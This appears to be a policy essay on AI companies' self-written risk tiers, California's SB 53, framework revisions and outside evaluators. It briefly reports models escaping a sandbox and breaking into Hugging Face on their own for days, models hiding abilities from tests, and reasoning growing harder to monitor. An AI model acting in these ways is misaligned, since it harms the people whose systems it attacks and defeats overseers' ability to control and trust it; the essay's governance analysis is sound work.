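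In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau made a broader case for duplication, arguing that overlapping agencies are not necessarily wasteful because a system with spare parts can be more reliable than any single part. This requires the parts to fail independently. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of them. But if 8% of dangerous models can fool every check, perhaps by recognising tests and hiding their abilities, adding more checks cannot bring the failure rate below 8%.

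Credit ratings failed in this second way. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that more than 80% of the tranches in their study had ratings from two or three agencies. They blame the collapse partly on statistical models that did not allow for many borrowers defaulting at once in a downturn. A second rating offered little protection when the agencies had made the same mistake.

A more basic problem is that each company normally applies its scheme only to its own models, so three companies with three schemes still give each model only one check. If each check misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, and each company has one such model, the chance that at least one gets through is 27%. A model gets redundant checks only when several schemes cover it, as when a company's framework, outside testers and European law all apply. Even then the checks are not fully independent, because the European code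 and the American state laws rely on thresholds the company wrote. The EU's compute threshold is more independent, since it covers a large model even if the company's own tests find nothing.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, defended systems with many separate decision-makers. In studies of American policing, she and her colleagues found that small departments generally served similar neighbourhoods at least as well as large centralised ones. Residents could see how their police behaved and were affected by it.

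That condition holds for some uses of AI. A city that buys a bad chatbot will hear complaints and can look at what its neighbours bought. It mostly fails for catastrophic risks, because a company that sets a lenient threshold for biological weapons endangers people everywhere, most of whom have no say in the threshold. In later work on climate change, Ostrom warned that having many centres can also let people game the rules or move their activities to where the rules are weakest.

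In their work on the European Union, Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin described a third way to benefit from variety. Governments agree on a broad goal, and each tries its own way of reaching it. They regularly report their results, compare them with the others' and have to explain poor ones. Then they revise both the methods and the goal. The variety is useful only if the governments compare their results.

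AI companies have the first half of this arrangement. They agreed in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks, and each wrote its own. They revise these thresholds often, and Anthropic published long explanations when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. But the companies don't regularly compare results on the same tests, and nobody makes a company explain why a threshold is looser than a competitor's. Stelling and colleagues' results suggest that good ideas spread slowly. On 16 of their 65 criteria, the best practice came from a company outside the five they consider the leading developers.

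OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could test whether their differences are useful by rating one model under all three schemes. If Google's scheme required nothing for a model that OpenAI's would stop, Google would have to defend its threshold or change it, and OpenAI might find that its own was too strict. But the companies would have to give one another's evaluators deep access to a model, which they have commercial reasons to refuse. A government testing institute could run the same test without giving any company access to a competitor's model.

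## Holding a company to tiers it wrote itself

California can fine a large AI company for breaking its own safety framework, but not for writing a weak one. SB 53, the state's frontier-AI law, made these formerly voluntary frameworks enforceable in court when it took effect in January 2026. Each company still decides most of what goes in its framework, much as a carmaker declares its own driving-automation level.

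### What SB 53 punishes

The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, the use of outside testers and incident response, but the law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four violations: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. Only the attorney general can sue, so a watchdog group that finds a company violating its own framework can do little more than complain.

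A company can change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. As written, this would let a company loosen a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and justify the change up to a month later. The law's good-faith exemption covers only statements that were false but reasonable, so a company that broke its framework by an honest mistake could still face a penalty.

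Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced public risk assessments of internal models with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The smallest company that counts as a large developer has revenue of a little over $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. For that company, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue, down from about a week's before the amendments.

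### The incentive to promise less

Suppose two companies release the same model. Company A has promised outside testing for any model that solves half of a set of hacking problems. Company B has promised "appropriate safeguards" for models with "significant" hacking ability. The model solves 60% of the problems, and neither company brings in outside testers. The attorney general has a strong case against A and a weak one against B for the same conduct. A's lawyers will probably suggest B's wording for the next version of A's promise, or they could keep the clear wording and raise the threshold to 95%.

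The usual reply is that published promises at least give someone something to enforce. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the law on related grounds. It argues that early rules may entrench bad policies because AI changes so fast, but that waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the disclosures. A company must also address all ten subjects, and critics can quote a vague answer against it.

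This reply works well for the frameworks that companies had already written when the law passed. Companies had made those promises fairly freely because breaking them risked only embarrassment. The reply works less well for later frameworks, because a precise promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one mostly avoids. The small fine reduces that risk, but it also gives companies less reason to keep their promises.

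### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test came within six weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53 by leaving out safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. Those safeguards are for misalignment, meaning that the model itself might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities.

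The argument was about two columns of a table. One lists the safeguards OpenAI requires, including protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High for cybersecurity, with no further condition. The other describes the risk that a model might get around OpenAI's controls if it combined hacking skill with "long-range autonomy", roughly the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. OpenAI argued that the safeguards therefore applied only to models with both. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

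Calvin has the better reading, since the column that sets the requirement doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some support, because the risk column explains what the safeguards are for. The accusation is weaker on another point, because the requirement concerns heavy use of the model inside OpenAI, so releasing it to the public did not by itself break the rule. Proving a violation would require showing how widely OpenAI's staff used the model and what protections were in place at the time, and outsiders could see neither.

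Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test, so it relied on indirect ones and its experts' judgement. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains evidence for both answers. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside laboratory's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

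OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It rated the model High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but it treated the extra safeguards as unnecessary because the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy. If it had asked whether it could rule out that autonomy, leaving out the safeguards would have been much harder to justify.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan wrote about the dispute again in July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026), and mentioned no ruling or penalty.

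By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. He also thought the models had, on a plain reading, reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development. But part of that level's definition requires attacks "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

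According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in under SB 53 because nobody was hurt and because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The second reason is less certain. An incident can be reportable without injury if a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls. The exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out that behaviour, and OpenAI was testing hacking. However, exploiting a software flaw may not count as deception.

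Other officials could still ask questions. On August 4, attorneys general from several states sent OpenAI a letter about the intrusion (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

### Where OpenAI put its promises

The Midas Project would find its argument harder to make today. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The new document copies the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical for hacking almost word for word, as Tier 2 and Tier 3. But it leaves out the column of required safeguards that Midas and OpenAI had argued about, as well as the pledge to halt development at Critical. OpenAI instead promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is above the levels it considers "acceptable".

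When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, its pledge to halt was therefore in the voluntary document. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so if OpenAI had ignored the pledge, the attorney general might have argued that the pledge was misleading. That would have been harder to prove than a breach of the framework.

OpenAI says it uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and that the framework and its enforceable document define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping the two separate is a sensible way to manage legal risk. It also fits the incentive described above, because the enforceable document contains fewer precise promises than the voluntary one.

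The law also seems to have prompted some additions. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the new document covers "harmful manipulation", using an approach it describes as exploratory. It also adopts California's figures for severe harm, which are far lower than OpenAI's own.

### How three companies rewrote their tiers

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, was the most controversial revision. The old policy said Anthropic would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Version 3.0 dropped this language, though the current version promises to delay some models in narrower circumstances. Version 3.0 also separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

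Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the strictest protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since RAND calls its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

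In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They point out that an escape clause in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They still worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

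Version 3.0's least explained change was to drop hacking, for which Anthropic had never set a threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation and guess that Anthropic no longer thought hacking was likely to cause a catastrophe. Two months after version 3.0 came out, Anthropic's Mythos Preview carried out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that what remains is "no commitments, only statements of intent". His evidence includes an old online exchange in which an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the revision, Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

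Mowshowitz agrees with Williams and Freund that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the old rule later. They disagree mainly about what Anthropic lost. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, while Mowshowitz thinks giving up the promise will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. Both views are compatible with the escape clause, which few people seem to have taken as seriously as the bold text promising a pause.

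Since the revision, outsiders know more about Anthropic's reasoning but have fewer promises to hold the company to. Before, they could see whether Anthropic had announced a pause but had little way of telling whether it should have. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers public models and some internal ones and explains why the company thinks it can proceed. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress on them, but the goals are not binding. An outside reviewer checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but the policy requires an independent review of a Risk Report only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted the report heavily.

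OpenAI's April 2025 revision drew less attention. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents it as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements. OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in how it ran the framework. Readers can no longer see a model move from Low to Medium, though the test scores in OpenAI's safety reports give more detail than those labels did.

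The revision also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. Outsiders would at least learn from the announcement that OpenAI had used the exception. But the last condition would still let OpenAI drop its safeguards to just above a lax competitor's level. Preventing this would depend on the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

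The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold for hacking as "pretty vague" and points out that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates their work. It also argues that the framework doesn't make clear how effective the safeguards against misuse have to be.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document in August 2026, after it had announced that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the controls it adopted in the meantime. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work covered. If staff cannot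 show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. These precautions are substantial, but outsiders can't check whether they meet the "Critical standard" for ending a halt, because the 2025 framework never defined it.

Google DeepMind added lower levels to its scale in April 2026. OpenAI had dropped its own lower levels because reaching them didn't trigger any action, but Google's require it to assess the remaining risk. Outsiders can now hold Google to a commitment that applies earlier, though Google still decides when a model has reached a level.

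Google still follows the general trend despite that addition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED.

### Outsiders with access

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. The AI Office can therefore test for itself whether a model has reached a tier, but the company still writes the tiers. Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

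Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff members of METR, an outside evaluator, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI described its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

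Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can penalise the bank, while METR has access by agreement and can only report. Still, people with such access could have settled the factual part of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by checking how widely OpenAI used the model internally and with what protections. METR now works with both companies, so it could also notice if they rated similar models differently, and report this if its agreements allow.

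California's officials see much less. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months, and the public cannot request them. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. Employees can report problems to the attorney general, but legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

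Carnegie's report concludes that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluators and more information about serious incidents. People who can do this work are in short supply and tend to change employers. Since contributing to the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser is now at OpenAI.

### A public list of judgement calls

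An inspector with access may still not know which decisions to question. Martino Lena argues that safety reports present many value judgments as technical steps. For example, when OpenAI counts a model's refusals as successes, it chooses to risk overestimating a dangerous ability rather than risk missing one. That choice determined whether Astra passed one of its biology tests.

Martino Lena also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Better tests could measure the loss of monitorability more exactly, but they could not determine how much loss is acceptable. A third example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Anthropic made both decisions itself, without a regulator's involvement.

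As a remedy, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office write and maintain a public taxonomy of these choices. It would list the points in a model's lifecycle that require such a judgement, perhaps following the stages in the EU's code of practice. Each company would report what it decided at each point and why. The AI Office would not require a particular answer, but it could see which companies tend to agree, which one is often the outlier, and whether a company's answers change just before a release.

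This would work better than comparing tier names. Models that two companies report at "Tier 2" may have little in common, but if one company counts refusals as successes and the other leaves them out, anyone can see the difference and recalculate the scores. The main risk is that companies would answer with standard phrases. The AI Office could reduce that risk by asking narrow questions, such as how refusals affect the score, rather than asking about a company's general approach. The office would also have to keep adding questions as testing methods changed.

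### Which tasks of oversight are possible

Outsiders can check whether a model has crossed a threshold its developer wrote if they have access and the wording is precise. If the threshold is "many" browsers and operating systems, an embedded assessor could count the ones the model had broken into, but the count would not settle whether they were "many". A court could settle it, and after several cases such words might acquire a fairly stable meaning, as "reasonable" has in other areas of law. But a company that disliked the first ruling could rewrite the threshold.

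Officials can also impose consequences, but only for breaking promises the company chose to make. In California, the company also chooses which document contains the enforceable promises. The EU's power to request corrective measures may be stronger because it doesn't depend on finding a broken promise, though it is only a few months old.

Self-written tiers are least useful for comparing companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI both comply fully with their frameworks, an inspector still can't tell from that which company accepts more risk. The inspector would have to set the tiers aside and compare results on the same tests, or the choices in a list like Martino Lena's.

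A company can easily correct a scheme it wrote, but outsiders have little power to make it do so. Each of the three companies revised its tiers without needing permission, and critics could only object. In California, SB 53 requires companies to publish their reasons for such changes, but no official can order a company to tighten a threshold.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That may be part of the motive, but OpenAI can tighten only its own framework, and a competitor's weak framework would remain legal until the legislature changed the law.
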